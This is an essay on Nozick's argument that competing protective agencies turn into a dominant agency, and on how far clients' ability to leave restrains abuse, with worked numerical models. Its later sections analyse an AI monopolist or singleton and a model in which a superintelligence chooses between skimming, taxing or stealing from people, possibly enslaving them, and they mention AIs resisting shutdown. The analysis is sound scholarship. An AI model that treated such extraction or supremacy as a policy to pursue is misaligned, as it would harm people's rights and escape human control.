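# Client exit and competition as checks on protective agencies, and what could replace them under an AI monopoly

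## What restrains a protective agency, and why does Nozick expect one to dominate?

A protective agency is a firm or association that people pay to defend their rights, judge their disputes and punish those who wrong them. Individualist anarchists, who hold that every state violates its subjects' rights, proposed such agencies as a replacement for public police and courts. In 1893, the American Benjamin Tucker described a society that relied entirely on private protection. Nozick (1974) disagreed with the anarchists in the best-known treatment of the idea, *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He argued that a market in protection would grow into a state without violating anyone's rights, even if nobody intended to create one.

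According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick (1938–2002) began work on a defence of the state after an encounter with the economist Murray Rothbard, the main champion of individualist anarchism in the later twentieth century. Nozick thought the anarchists had a serious case. A state punishes people who use force without its permission, though it uses force itself, and it makes some people pay for the protection of others. Anarchists hold that a private person who did either of these things would violate rights, and that a state has no special right to do them. Nozick wanted to show that this objection does not defeat a minimal state, which only protects people against force, theft, fraud and breach of contract, and protects everyone in its territory.

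A market in protection appeals to the anarchists largely because it gives unhappy clients options. They can use exit, which means leaving a provider for another one or for none, or voice, which means trying to change a provider from within by complaint, protest or vote. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* compares exit from an agency to changing insurance companies, and describes the complaint against monopoly as a lack of recourse for someone whose only protector neglects her or violates her rights itself. Nozick started from the same competing firms and free clients, but argued that they lead to a single agency anyway. If he is right, competition tends to eliminate the alternatives that make exit a check on agencies. The question of what then restrains the surviving agency applies to firms and states, and also to a single AI system that holds decisive power over enforcement.

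### From the state of nature to firms that sell protection

Nozick starts from what the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke called the state of nature, in which people have moral rights but no government. They may do as they like with themselves and their possessions as long as they don't harm anyone else's life, health, liberty or possessions. When somebody breaks that rule, the victim may take compensation, and anyone may punish the offender in proportion to the offence. In *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke argued that people would give up this freedom because their enjoyment of it is very uncertain, since most people are "no strict observers of equity and justice".

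The trouble comes less from villains than from ordinary people judging their own cases. They overestimate the harm they have suffered and punish too harshly, which gives the person they punish a grievance and starts a feud that nobody can reliably end. If one side promises to stop, the other still can't be sure that it no longer feels entitled to anything. Some victims are also too weak to enforce their rights against a stronger wrongdoer. Locke concluded that civil government was the proper remedy. Nozick thought we should first work out what people could arrange among themselves without a government, and only then ask how much trouble remains and whether a government would be worse.

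The simplest arrangement is a mutual-protection association, in which all members come when any member calls. Its two defects are that everyone is permanently on call and that any member, however bad-tempered or paranoid, can summon the rest. Members may also quarrel with each other. If an association stayed out of these quarrels, factions would form and fight, and a prudent aggressor would join as many associations as possible so that none of them would act against him. Nozick therefore expects the associations that survive to adopt some procedure for finding out who is in the right.

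Nozick expects protective associations to try to decide disputes between members correctly, because most people will prefer to join one that does. An association could instead use an arbitrary procedure, such as siding with whichever member complains first. Here clients' choices improve the quality of justice, as the anarchists hope, because an association that decides cases carelessly has trouble finding members.

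Division of labour removes the burden of being on call. Associations hire people to protect their members, entrepreneurs sell protection, and clients choose among policies that differ in coverage and price. A client could hire one party to judge and another to enforce, much as some people today take disputes to religious courts. Nozick still expects the same agency to handle detection, judgment and punishment, because a judgment is of little use to the winner unless someone can enforce it against the loser.

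A protective agency does not want a client's private revenge to draw it into a fight, so it will refuse to defend him against counter-retaliation unless it approved his retaliation beforehand. The client keeps his right to enforce his own claims but in practice stops using it, at least against other clients of the same agency. His safety then depends on how well the agency performs and on what he can do if it performs badly.

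### When agencies disagree

At first several agencies serve the same area. Suppose a client of one accuses a client of another. If both agencies look into the matter and reach the same verdict, little trouble follows. If they reach different verdicts, one agency sets out to punish a man whom the other has undertaken to defend. Nozick thinks only three outcomes are worth considering:

- **One agency wins the battles.** Clients of the losing agency get poor protection whenever they quarrel with clients of the winner, so they leave and sign up with the winner.
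- **Each agency wins near its own base.** A client whose home lies in the rival's stronghold has reason to relocate towards her own agency's base or to sign up with the rival. The result is a border, about as prone to conflict as a border between states.
- **The agencies are evenly matched.** They fight often and inconclusively, or foresee that they would, and agree to send contested cases to a common court. They may also agree on rules about which of them has jurisdiction.

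However the conflict goes, almost everyone in a territory ends up under one system that judges between their claims and enforces their rights. From here on, "the dominant agency" means the single agency, or single federation of agencies, that runs this system. Counting a federation as one agency is contestable, and *Minimal State*, an encyclopedia entry on Libertarianism.org, includes Rothbard among those who contested it.

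The routes to dominance differ in what clients have to do. When one agency beats another, or a border forms between them, clients bring about the dominance by moving. When agencies set up a common court, their executives can bring it about without consulting clients, and no client has to switch. A client in such a federation can still leave one member firm for another with lower prices or politer staff, but she remains subject to the common court. If the court wronged her, changing firms does little for her.

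Nozick's list also describes only two agencies at a time. With more than two, the first might beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first, leaving no winner for clients to flee to. Nozick saw this problem and left it in an endnote as an exercise for the reader. Presumably the answer is that agencies in this position would find the fighting expensive and negotiate a common court, which would bring them back to a federation. That seems plausible enough, though it depends on the executives finding terms they all prefer to fighting.

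### Why protection differs from other goods

Nozick thought that creating and maintaining a monopoly outside the market for protection usually takes government intervention, so he had to explain why protection would be an exception.

Nozick expects one agency to dominate because the worth of protection is relative. It depends on how strong other people's protectors are. Buyers also judge fine watches by comparison, but two makers of very fine watches can both stay in business, whereas protective agencies meet in violent conflict as well as competing for customers, and only one can prevail when they clash. A second-best policy also loses value as more people buy the best one, because it fails against each of them. Nozick concludes that customers will not stay with the lesser product and that the firms selling it fall into a declining spiral.

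To illustrate the spiral, suppose a town of 100 people has two agencies, one with 60 clients and the other with 40. The larger agency wins every dispute between them, and each resident is equally likely to fall out with any of the other 99. A client of the smaller agency then faces the stronger side in 60 of 99 possible disputes, or about 61%. If ten of her fellow clients switch to the larger agency, that rises to 70 of 99, or about 71%, even though her own agency's staff are as honest and diligent as before.

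| Clients of the larger agency | Clients of the smaller agency | Chance that a client of the smaller agency faces the larger one in a random dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 61% |
| 70 | 30 | 71% |
| 80 | 20 | 81% |
| 90 | 10 | 91% |
| 99 | 1 | 100% |

Each client who leaves adds about one percentage point to the exposure of everyone who stays. The smaller agency could try to keep its clients by charging less. If losing a dispute costs $1,000, a client who always loses to the stronger side would want about $606 off per dispute to stay when clients are split 60 to 40, and about $707 off when they are split 70 to 30. So the agency has to offer bigger discounts out of a shrinking income, while its rival has more money to spend on strength.

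The example exaggerates in at least one respect, because facing the stronger agency matters only when the two agencies disagree about the verdict. If they disagree in one case out of ten, the 61% and 71% shrink to roughly 6% and 7%, and a discount or a reputation for good service might well keep clients from moving. Clients still have a reason to prefer the larger agency, but its strength depends on how often agencies disagree and how reliably the larger one wins, and Nozick estimates neither. His claim that customers will not settle for the lesser good is most convincing where disagreements are frequent and one side nearly always wins them, but a market for protection under those conditions is already close to a war.

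### Switching as the engine of dominance

In most markets, customers who leave a bad firm discipline it without making its other customers worse off, and those customers benefit if the firm improves. In the town of 100, the ten who switch make the remaining 30 less safe. They also reward the larger agency for being strong, whether or not it is fair. An unscrupulous agency that keeps winning will draw clients from a scrupulous one that keeps losing, provided it treats its own clients tolerably and saves its worst conduct for outsiders. Exit is still a check, since a client whose agency cheats her can leave. But leaving a careless agency for the larger one also helps build a monopoly. Once all 100 people have signed up with one firm, a dissatisfied client can only go without protection or help start a rival from almost nothing.

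Nozick asks whether anarchists who foresee where this process leads, and dread it, could refuse to join. He models the choice as a game between two people. If only one joins the dominant agency, that person gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both join, each gets 5. If neither joins, each gets *x*, the value of life in an unorganised state of nature. As long as *x* is less than 10, both will join and get 5, because joining is better whatever the other person does: it yields 5 instead of 0 if the other joins, and 10 instead of *x* if the other stays out.

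If *x* lies between 5 and 10, both would have done better had neither joined, but each had a reason to join regardless. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. Some political theorists present the state as the solution to such dilemmas, but Nozick remarks that in this case the state would be the unfortunate outcome of one. His argument that a dominant agency will emerge therefore does not depend on people being glad of it afterwards. In a large population the incentive to join is even stronger, because one person's abstention will not stop the state from forming and will leave that person exposed. Nozick makes exceptions for people with unusual motives, such as pacifists who refuse to support any institution that uses force.

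Expectations can speed up one agency's rise to dominance. Nozick compares choosing an agency to how teenagers in a neighbourhood choose a place to meet. It hardly matters which place it is, as long as everyone goes there, and once a place has caught on, each newcomer has a reason to go there too. To the extent that people choose an agency this way, it leads because they expect others to choose it, so its lead is weak evidence of its merits.

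None of this gives the dominant agency a right to hold its clients. Nozick argues that it may not invoke self-defence to forbid people from joining a competitor, even though a growing competitor might one day threaten it. He reasons that if an act is harmless in itself and leads to harm only if the person later makes a further, wrongful decision, others may not prohibit it just because it makes that decision more likely. Joining a rival agency is such an act, and so is strengthening one, even where the weaker agencies together might come to outmatch the dominant one.

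So the client keeps her full right to leave, but her outside option, the best thing she can get by leaving, gets worse. Nozick acknowledges that the dominant agency has a significant market advantage, because it can promise its customers that nobody will use on them any procedure of justice it has not approved, and no newcomer can match that promise. Unlike a new insurance company, which can offer a policy as good as the incumbent's on the day it opens, a new protective agency, on Nozick's account of what agencies sell, has to offer an inferior product until it is nearly as strong as the agency it hopes to replace.

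### Counterweights to an outlaw agency

Nozick first assumes that every agency tries in good faith to respect people's rights. He then imagines an "outlaw" agency, one that commits aggression against people under the name of protection, and asks what would restrain it.

Other agencies might unite to restrain a protective agency, but whether that works depends heavily on timing. If three agencies in a town have 40, 30 and 30 clients, and strength goes with numbers, the two smaller ones can together restrain the largest. Once the largest has 60 of the 100 clients, no coalition against it would win. Coalitions can therefore work early, when no single agency is strong enough to do its worst, but they become less effective as the need for them grows.

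People might also boycott the outlaw's clients, refusing to trade or deal with them, partly to give the agency fewer occasions to meddle in their own affairs. Membership would then be less attractive, and the outlaw would have more difficulty recruiting. Nozick doubts that this would do much. It requires very optimistic assumptions about what an agency and its clients could not keep secret. It also has to outweigh the appeal of more extensive coverage than an honest agency would provide, perhaps including support for clients who are in the wrong. A client who can shop elsewhere in town may accept a partial boycott in exchange for that coverage. Boycotters also lose business. A baker who refuses to serve the clients of an agency with 60 members turns away most of the town, and the baker's losses increase as the outlaw grows. Boycotts look most promising against small outlaws, which other agencies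 could probably handle anyway.

Nozick shows most confidence in the loss of voluntary cooperation as a restraint. People obey a state, pay its taxes and fight its battles partly because they accept its claim to legitimacy and think they have some duty to do so. An agency that simply plunders makes no such claim. People would see themselves as its victims rather than its citizens, and it would have to take by force everything that a state gets freely. In an endnote, Nozick cites writers on civil resistance, including Gene Sharp and Adam Roberts, on how governments depend on this cooperation.

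The argument is good, but it covers only open aggressors, since Nozick specifies an agency that pillages "under no plausible claim of justice". An agency with a plausible claim, one that runs courts and publishes its procedures but is biased or cruel to unpopular people, would keep much of the cooperation that a state enjoys. Most abuses of power by established authorities look more like this than like pillage. A dominant agency can also more easily make its claim plausible, because nearly everybody already pays it and relies on its verdicts.

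In this discussion Nozick asks in brackets, "What actual counterweights are there to the power of a state?" and moves on without answering. The question is fair, because it would be odd to reject private agencies for lacking safeguards that states also lack. But it raises a bigger problem for his own theory than he acknowledges, because he argues that the market in protection turns into a state, or something very like one. By then the rival agencies that might have united against the dominant agency have shrunk or joined it, and nearly everyone needed for a boycott is one of its clients. Whatever restrains the dominant agency at that stage must be whatever restrains states, which Nozick has not described.

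Nozick hints at an answer near the end of the book, where he remarks that people's conclusions about the proper controls on a central authority will shape the internal structure of the agencies they choose to join. Clients might use exit while it still has force to secure voice, or some other internal control, for the time when exit has less. This strategy is sensible, but it requires clients to care about an agency's constitution as well as its record of winning, and the example of the town suggests that they are mostly under pressure to put winning first.

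### From dominant agency to minimal state, and the AI monopolist

The dominant agency becomes a minimal state in two further steps. First, it announces that it will punish anyone who uses a procedure of justice on its clients that it judges unreliable or unfair. Nozick holds that everybody has the right to resist such procedures, but only the strongest party can act on its own judgment against all others, so the agency gains a monopoly in fact without claiming one by right. He calls the result an ultraminimal state, which monopolises force but protects only those who pay. Second, the agency compensates non-clients, because its prohibition leaves them unable to enforce their own rights against its clients. Nozick argues that whoever imposes such a disadvantage for their own safety must compensate for it. The cheapest way is to protect non-clients in their disputes with clients, below the usual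 price if they cannot afford it. The agency then protects everyone in the territory. Nozick concedes that its operators might decline to take this second step, and says he has assumed that people will generally do what morality requires.

Nozick's dominant agency is strong only relative to the other agencies in its territory. A combination of weaker ones might overtake it, and Nozick says it has no right to stop them from trying. An AI monopolist, by definition, is a single AI system that enforces the rules and that no person, state or other AI can successfully resist, alone or together. This is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines one as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, whose powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. That definition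 leaves open who or what the agency is, whereas an AI monopolist is a machine that does the enforcing itself and may rule one territory or the whole world.

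## How much abuse can the threat of leaving prevent?

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of how leaving disciplines an organisation. Every organisation performs badly at times, and Hirschman asked how its managers find out and what makes them fix the problem. Customers can complain, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit and which cuts revenue until managers find the fault. Leaving is easier for an unhappy customer because she doesn't have to explain herself or persuade anybody, but managers learn only that something is wrong and have to work out what.

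An organization doesn't always improve when people leave it. The political theorist Robert Taylor, in *Exit Left*, recounts Hirschman's example of a state school that gets worse. The parents who care most about education, and can pay for it, move their children to private schools, so the state school loses the people who would have fought hardest to improve it. It also comes under little financial pressure because, unlike a private school, it doesn't have to make ends meet. Taylor concludes that exit can be fully effective only where the law permits it, people can afford it and it hurts the abuser. In Hirschman's example, poor parents can't afford to leave, and the school loses little money when rich ones do.

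The threat of leaving can work even if nobody leaves. Taylor thinks readers have neglected this part of Hirschman's book, and illustrates it with divorce. A husband who knows that his wife could divorce him and manage on her own has a reason to listen to her complaints, so she may never need to leave. So the number of clients who leave a protective agency is poor evidence of how it treats them. An agency may lose nobody because it treats its clients well for fear of losing them, or because they have nowhere else to go.

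### Four tasks

In a market for protection, clients' ability to leave and rivalry between agencies together detect mistreatment, penalise it, let individuals escape it, and resist it by force.

| Task | How exit and rivalry do it | Where they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect mistreatment | Each client judges her own treatment and can compare it with what other agencies offer | The abuse is secret, or she has nothing to compare it with |
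| Penalise it | The agency loses her fees, and perhaps those of people who hear her story | The agency gains more from the abuse than it loses in fees |
| Let the individual escape it | She signs up with another agency | The agency is holding her, or nobody else will take her |
| Resist it by force | Her new agency defends her against the old one | The old agency is much stronger |

The philosopher Roderick Long, in *Market Anarchism as Constitutionalism*, expects changing protective agencies to be as easy as changing long-distance telephone companies. The paperwork may be that easy, but a protective agency, unlike a telephone company, may still want to punish a former client, and it employs people who can. The client therefore needs a new agency that is willing and able to protect her from the old one. If she is leaving the only strong agency in the market, she might have several others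 to choose from but none strong enough to protect her.

Exit can also do one of the other tasks without doing another. A client who pays low fees may escape a bad agency without hurting it. Clients who cancel in protest at their agency's treatment of a prisoner may cost it a lot of money, but that doesn't free the prisoner. A replacement for exit has to do all four tasks, and one that does a single task well, such as detection, may do nothing for the rest.

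### How much mistreatment a client will tolerate

A simple calculation shows how much protection exit gives a client. Let *V* be what her present agency is worth to her when it treats her properly, *O* the value of her outside option, *C* the cost of switching and *M* the mistreatment she expects if she stays, all in the same units. Staying gives her *V* − *M* and leaving gives her *O* − *C*. She stays as long as *V* − *M* is at least *O* − *C*, which means as long as

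*M* ≤ *V* − *O* + *C*.

Suppose a client's agency is worth 100 to her, the next best agency is worth 95, and she would lose 8 by switching. She will tolerate mistreatment up to 100 − 95 + 8 = 13. If the other agencies disappear and her only alternative is to go unprotected, which is worth 20 to her, she will tolerate up to 100 − 20 + 8 = 88. Her legal right to leave and the loss from switching are the same in both cases. Each point her best alternative loses in value lets the agency mistreat her by one more point before she leaves.

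Hirschman gave the cost of switching little weight, writing in a later article on exit and voice that he had considered exit generally costless except where loyalty was present. That is reasonable for a shopper choosing between brands, but a client of a protective agency may have a case pending, a contract with months to run, or a few dangerous weeks without cover between agencies. Loyalty also adds to *C*, because a client who would feel like a traitor for leaving tolerates more abuse.

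In Gehlbach's game-theoretic *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, leaders can prevent harmful exits by choosing their policies appropriately. By the same logic, 13 is the most the agency can impose without losing her. An agency that knows her circumstances and cares only about its own gain has reason to impose all of it. It may impose less if it has to guess her circumstances, since going too far could lose it a client, or if it cares about more than its own gain.

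An agency that becomes much better at its job can treat its clients worse without losing them. If *V* rises from 100 to 130 and nothing else changes, the mistreatment clients will tolerate rises from 13 to 43, because they don't want to give up such good protection. An agency can also get away with more mistreatment by raising *C*, through long contracts or a refusal to hand over case records, or by lowering *O*, through a reputation for being hard on former clients.

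The outside option also depends on how rival agencies behave. Suppose two agencies would each be worth 100 to a client if they behaved properly, but both impose mistreatment of 30. A client of either has an outside option of 70 and, with a switching cost of 8, will tolerate mistreatment of up to 38, so nobody leaves. To win her over, the other agency would have to reduce its own mistreatment below 22. It may well do this to gain clients, but until some agency does, the right to leave does not lower the common level of abuse, because clients leave only when their agency is worse than a rival by more than the switching cost.

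Finally, *M* includes only the mistreatment the client expects in the future. If an agency wrongs her badly once but convinces her that it won't happen again, she has no reason to leave by this measure. Real clients might still leave out of anger, and an agency that expects this has more reason to avoid mistreating them.

### Rivals that do not exist yet

If Nozick is right about where the market leads, a client eventually has no rival agency to turn to, and her position looks like the one with a tolerance of 88. Long replies with the Austrian school's view that a field is not a monopoly as long as new firms may enter it at any time, even if no competitor exists now. He uses this against people who say that agencies with a common set of laws have become a state, arguing that the system is still competitive if anybody can start a new security agency under those laws.

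The threat of entry can restrain a firm that has no current competitors. In the calculation above, *O* becomes the best deal that a new agency could offer. The value of that deal depends on the cost of entry and on what the incumbent can do to entrants.

Suppose an incumbent has 100 clients, and an entrant could serve them equally well but has to spend 1,000 to open. If all 100 switch, the entrant has to recover 10 from each, so joining it is worth 90 and the incumbent's clients will tolerate mistreatment of up to 18. That is not much worse than 13, and it supports Long. But if only ten switch, the entrant has to recover 100 from each, and joining it is worth nothing. Going unprotected is then the better alternative, and clients will again tolerate up to 88. Each client would join the entrant if she expected the others to, but she may well stay with the incumbent because she doesn't expect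 them to switch.

The threat of leaving is weaker still if the incumbent can crush new agencies. Suppose a new agency would attract everyone if it survived, but clients think there is an even chance that the incumbent will destroy it and leave them unprotected. Joining is then worth halfway between 90 and 20, or 55, and clients will tolerate 53. The incumbent may not have to attack anyone, as long as clients believe it would. It could also treat everybody well until the new agency runs out of money, then resume the abuse.

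Long argues that an agency that fights instead of going to arbitration has higher costs, charges higher premiums and loses customers to more peaceful competitors. Governments are more warlike, he argues, because they can pass the cost of a war to taxpayers, who can escape it only by moving abroad. The argument works when there are several agencies of similar strength. A dominant agency can shut down a firm with ten clients at little expense, and its own clients have no cheaper agency to go to. Long defines a competitive field as one that firms are permitted to enter, but permission is not enough to restrain a dominant agency. Entry also has to be affordable, and somebody has to stop the incumbent from crushing the entrant.

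### An AI that can trade, skim or steal

So far the client has been able to hurt her agency by withholding fees. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks whether leaving could restrain something that can take her money without her consent. He imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that gives no weight to human welfare and wants something people own, such as zinc for making paperclips. If punishing a theft would harm people less than the theft itself, their threat to punish is credible and the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then supposes that nobody can punish the AI, but that other AIs of equal strength control the neighbouring areas. Each can take what it likes from the people in its own area and nothing from its rivals.

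In every period the AI may trade, skim or steal. It never trades, because paying for zinc always leaves it worse off than skimming. Skimming means taking less than it could and leaving people enough that they prefer to stay. If it steals, people move part of their production to a rival's area for good. Four quantities decide what the AI does:

- *S* is what it gets in the period when it steals.
- *T* is what it gets in each period if it skims.
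- *s* is what is left for it to take in each period after a theft. Thompson assumes that *S* is larger than *T*, and *T* larger than *s*.
- *d* is its patience, a number between 0 and 1. An AI with a *d* of 0.9 values a unit of zinc next period as much as 0.9 of a unit now.

Skimming for ever is worth *T* + *dT* + *d*²*T* and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1 − *d*). Stealing is worth *S* now and *s* in each later period, or *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) and rearranging gives Thompson's condition. The AI skims if

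*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right-hand side is the immediate gain from stealing instead of skimming. The left-hand side is the drop in takings that follows a theft, discounted because it comes later. With *S* = 100, *T* = 60 and *s* = 20, the condition is 80*d* ≥ 40, so the AI skims if its patience is at least 0.5. If it could still take 50 per period after a theft, the condition would be 50*d* ≥ 40 and the threshold would rise to 0.8. The table gives the total value of each course to the AI.

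| Patience (*d*) | Skimming | Stealing, if *s* = 20 | Stealing, if *s* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 113 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 120 | 150 |
| 0.6 | 150 | 130 | 175 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 180 | 300 |
| 0.9 | 600 | 280 | 550 |

An AI with a patience of 0.6 skims if people can take most of their production with them when they leave, but steals if half of its original haul would remain after they left. Farmers and miners are therefore in more danger than programmers, who can take their skills with them.

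Thompson calls this a "market for theft" and then considers cases without one, where people can't flee, the AIs collude, or one AI is far stronger than the rest. The AI then has a different reason for restraint, which Thompson takes from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats. A ruler with a secure hold on people has a stake in what they produce. People who have lost everything have less reason to produce more, so the AI's takings after a theft again fall to *s*. Thompson calls the milder option taxing in this case, but it still brings the AI *T* per period, and the condition for choosing it over theft has the same form as before.

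A sufficiently patient AI therefore treats people equally well in both versions of the model. The versions differ in how much people lose under an impatient AI. If they can flee, they bear the full theft once and then a smaller loss in each period under the AI they fled to. If they can't, they bear the full loss in every period. Suppose people lose 60 per period to skimming or taxation, 100 to full theft, and 70 after fleeing. Over ten periods, they lose 600 under a patient AI, with or without rivals. Under an impatient one, they lose 730 if they can flee and 1,000 if they can't. On these assumptions, exit mainly limits what people lose under an impatient ruler.

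Being able to flee to a rival AI protects clients only if the rival would take less from them. Thompson suggests that a rival might take less because it wants less zinc, is more benevolent or has a comparative advantage in stealing. If all the AIs want zinc equally badly and are equally impatient, fleeing from one to another achieves little.

The condition has the same form in both versions, but rivals could change the numbers in it. If flight removes more production than discouragement would, *s* is lower and the AI has more reason to hold back. But rivals may also force the AI to skim less in order to keep people, which gives it less reason to hold back. With *S* = 100 and *s* = 20, lowering *T* from 60 to 40 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, because the AI gives up less by stealing when restraint earns it less. Competition would therefore improve people's lives under a patient AI,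 but the AI would need to be more patient to keep holding back.

Thompson expects a digital AI to be very patient, since it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. He also warns against deliberately building short-sighted AIs. Some safety researchers favour them because they might be less inclined to seek power or resist shutdown, but one that became powerful anyway would have more reason to take everything at once than a patient one would.

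A long life may not be enough to prevent theft, though. An AI that can put stolen zinc to productive use has a reason to want it now. If its resources would grow by 25% per period, a unit today is worth 1.25 units next period, which has the same effect as a *d* of 0.8. In the example with *s* = 50, any faster growth makes theft the better choice, however long the AI expects to live. A young superintelligence with a lot to build might grow much more than 25% in the time people take to recover from a theft. For restraint to be the better choice, the AI also has to expect to keep its hold on the population, and strong rivals make that less certain.

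All of this assumes that the AI wants what people produce. Thompson defends the assumption with comparative advantage. Even if the AI makes zinc better than people do, its computing power may be worth more in other work, such as designing spacecraft, so it gains by leaving the zinc to them. This gives the AI a reason to let people work if nobody would otherwise do the job, but a weaker reason to leave them the land and energy they live on if its own machines could get more out of these resources. In the model, *s* would then be at least as large as *T*, and no amount of patience below 1 would satisfy the condition. Trade in the other direction may fail too. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) presents a model in which much weaker agents end up not using the services of far stronger ones at all.

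Thompson's last variant depends even more directly on the AI wanting what people produce. The AI has only one chance to take from people, so it has no future income to protect, and people respond by producing just enough to live on. Since the AI can't steal zinc that nobody has made, it pays for it in advance, provided it is patient enough to wait for delivery. This check works even if people have nowhere to flee, but it requires them to live at subsistence until the AI makes an offer.

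The restraint Thompson describes also falls far short of the protection of their rights that Nozick's clients pay for. An AI that skims still takes people's property by force in every period. Thompson accepts that it might enslave them, and expects only that it would leave them enough to stay productive. Because the AI is interested in their output, it has no reason to respect the rights of anyone who produces little.

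### Clients an agency can single out

Thompson treats humanity as a single player that sees every theft and responds to it. Real clients decide separately, and most hear about other people's treatment late or not at all, so an agency or an AI that robs one person in a thousand does not set off a mass departure.

An agency can stay within the tolerance figure of 13 while severely abusing a few clients. Suppose it picks one client in a hundred at random and wrongs her so badly that she loses 500, perhaps by convicting her of something she didn't do. The expected loss to each client is only 5, so the others can know about the practice and still find it worthwhile to stay. If the agency picks its victims from an unpopular minority, the majority expects to lose nothing and has even less reason to leave.

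The victim herself may be unable to leave. If she is in the agency's prison, she can't. If she is free, other agencies may refuse her because they would inherit her quarrel with a powerful opponent. Her outside option may therefore be worth 20 while her neighbour's is worth 95. The agency also may not try to keep her. If it earns 3 a year from her fees and can gain 50 by ruling against her in favour of a wealthier client, it will do so and let her leave.

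Mobile clients sometimes protect immobile ones. Suppose that switching costs most clients 8 and the rest 60, because they are old, ill or far from any other agency. With an outside option of 95, mobile clients tolerate up to 13 units of mistreatment and immobile ones up to 65. Suppose also that the agency must treat everyone alike and gains one unit from each unit of mistreatment. If 10 of its 100 clients are immobile, it gains 1,300 by imposing 13 on everyone but only 650 by imposing 65 on the few who would stay, so it chooses 13. If 30 are immobile, imposing 65 on them brings in 1,950, so the agency does better to let the others leave, ignoring lost fees. If it can treat the groups differently, it imposes 13 on mobile clients and 65 on immobile ones, whatever the mix.

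Taylor describes a similar pattern over time. When exit first becomes easier, the best-off leave, and the people who stay behind lose their most effective allies. If it becomes easier still, the most vulnerable can also leave, or credibly threaten to, and may end up safer than when nobody could go. Taylor therefore wants to spend public money on making exit easier, through better information, relocation vouchers and a basic income. In the example, a grant that cut the immobile clients' switching cost from 60 to 8 would reduce their tolerance from 65 to 13. Such spending works well for clients held back by poverty or distance, but it doesn't free prisoners or oblige any agency to accept a client whose enemies are too strong.

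### People who are not clients

Exit gives an agency a reason to please its clients, and some of them want things that harm other people. Suppose a town has 90 clients and 10 people who belong to no agency, and one agency refuses to hear complaints from outsiders. Its clients can then cheat them safely. If all 90 clients join, each gains 2 on average, or 180 in total, and each outsider loses 18. A second agency that gives outsiders a fair hearing is worth 2 less to its clients. If switching is easy, clients who don't mind the cheating will move to the first agency. In this case the threat of leaving works against the agency that behaves well, and it does so more strongly when leaving is easier.

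Long answers that aggression is expensive and that under competition the people who want it have to pay for it. He imagines a security company that charges 100 a month for basic protection against force and fraud, and another 800 for spying on the neighbours to make sure they aren't taking drugs or playing violent video games. Long argues that plenty of people would vote for such intrusions if taxpayers shared the cost, but few would pay the 800 themselves.

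This argument is strong when the victims have their own protectors. The extra charge is high because those protectors will resist, and somebody has to pay for the fighting. Spying on people whom no agency defends takes a few staff and some equipment, and cheating them costs even less. Aggression therefore gets cheaper as one agency becomes dominant and the people outside it become fewer and weaker.

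Long also argues that agencies will negotiate because customers will avoid "surrender-prone" agencies as well as warlike ones. But to a client who expects accusations, an agency that hands him over whenever an outsider has a good case against him will look surrender-prone. Agencies can settle on fair terms with each other because each can threaten the other. An outsider with no agency has no such leverage, and no fees to withdraw. Nozick's dominant agency owes such people protection as compensation, but clients who would rather not pay for it can threaten to leave if the agency provides it.

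## How much of the theory's appeal depends on being able to leave?

Clients who can leave may push an agency to treat outsiders badly, so someone who cares about everybody's rights might ask why a theory like Nozick's should give exit any weight. The answer depends on whether the theory is meant to show only that the minimal state is right, or also that it is inspiring. Nozick calls it "inspiring as well as right" in his preface, which is quoted in a review from the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE). Such a state could be right even if nobody has a good alternative to it, but people would then have less reason to find it inspiring.

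### What the argument needs in order to be valid

Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, finds three possible justifications of a state in Nozick's book. The state might be better than the best anarchy people could realistically hope for, it might be an improvement if it arose, or it might arise without anyone doing wrong. Exit would matter a good deal when comparing life under a state with life without one. But Nozick relies mostly on the third justification, which is about how the agency came to power.

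Warren considers a weak and a strong reading of Nozick's claim. On the weak reading, Nozick shows only that a minimal state could be justified without everyone's consent, which would refute anarchists who insist on universal consent. On the strong reading, he shows that a minimal state would have arisen if nobody had violated anyone's rights, and that this justifies having one now. Similarly, a stolen car should be returned because the owner would still have it if the thief had not taken it. Warren thinks the argument fails on both readings, largely because it relies on a restricted conception of natural rights rather than an absolute one. Neither reading specifies how many agencies a client must be able to choose from.

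If this is all that matters, exit is a question of prudence. A client would be wise to want a good alternative, but lacking one doesn't mean that anyone has wronged her. Nozick holds later in the book that a choice among poor options is still voluntary if the people who narrowed the options acted within their rights. A client who signs up with the only agency left has therefore consented, provided that the others closed because their own clients left.

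Nozick's argument needs clients to have the right to leave. He says that the dominant agency is more entitled to act than a small one because more people have authorised it to act for them, but that it is not entitled to be dominant. An agency that kept its clients by force would be acting for people who had withdrawn their authorisation. But clients can have the right to leave without having a good alternative, so the argument would be just as valid if their outside options became almost worthless.

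The argument also depends on agencies acting in good faith. James Dale Davidson objected in 1977 that Nozick gives no reason to expect a dominant agency to serve people who don't pay, since monopolies don't usually do so. Cofone (2013), in *La mano invisible aplaude de nuevo* ("The Invisible Hand Applauds Again"), answers that Nozick was describing what a state may legitimately do, not predicting what it would do. Nozick spends much of his book arguing that real states overstep their limits, so he can hardly have thought that every dominant agency would respect them. This is a good defence of the argument's validity, but it means that the argument describes what an agency's operators owe without giving clients any reason to expect it from them.

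Exit may still affect validity through Nozick's duty to compensate people for prohibitions that disadvantage them. In *The Invisible Hand Strikes Back* (1977), a reply to Nozick's book, the American libertarian Roy Childs pointed out that the dominant agency's own clients may benefit from the existence of rivals, which they see as a check on it. If the agency's prohibitions drive the rivals out, those clients lose that benefit too, and Nozick offers them no compensation.

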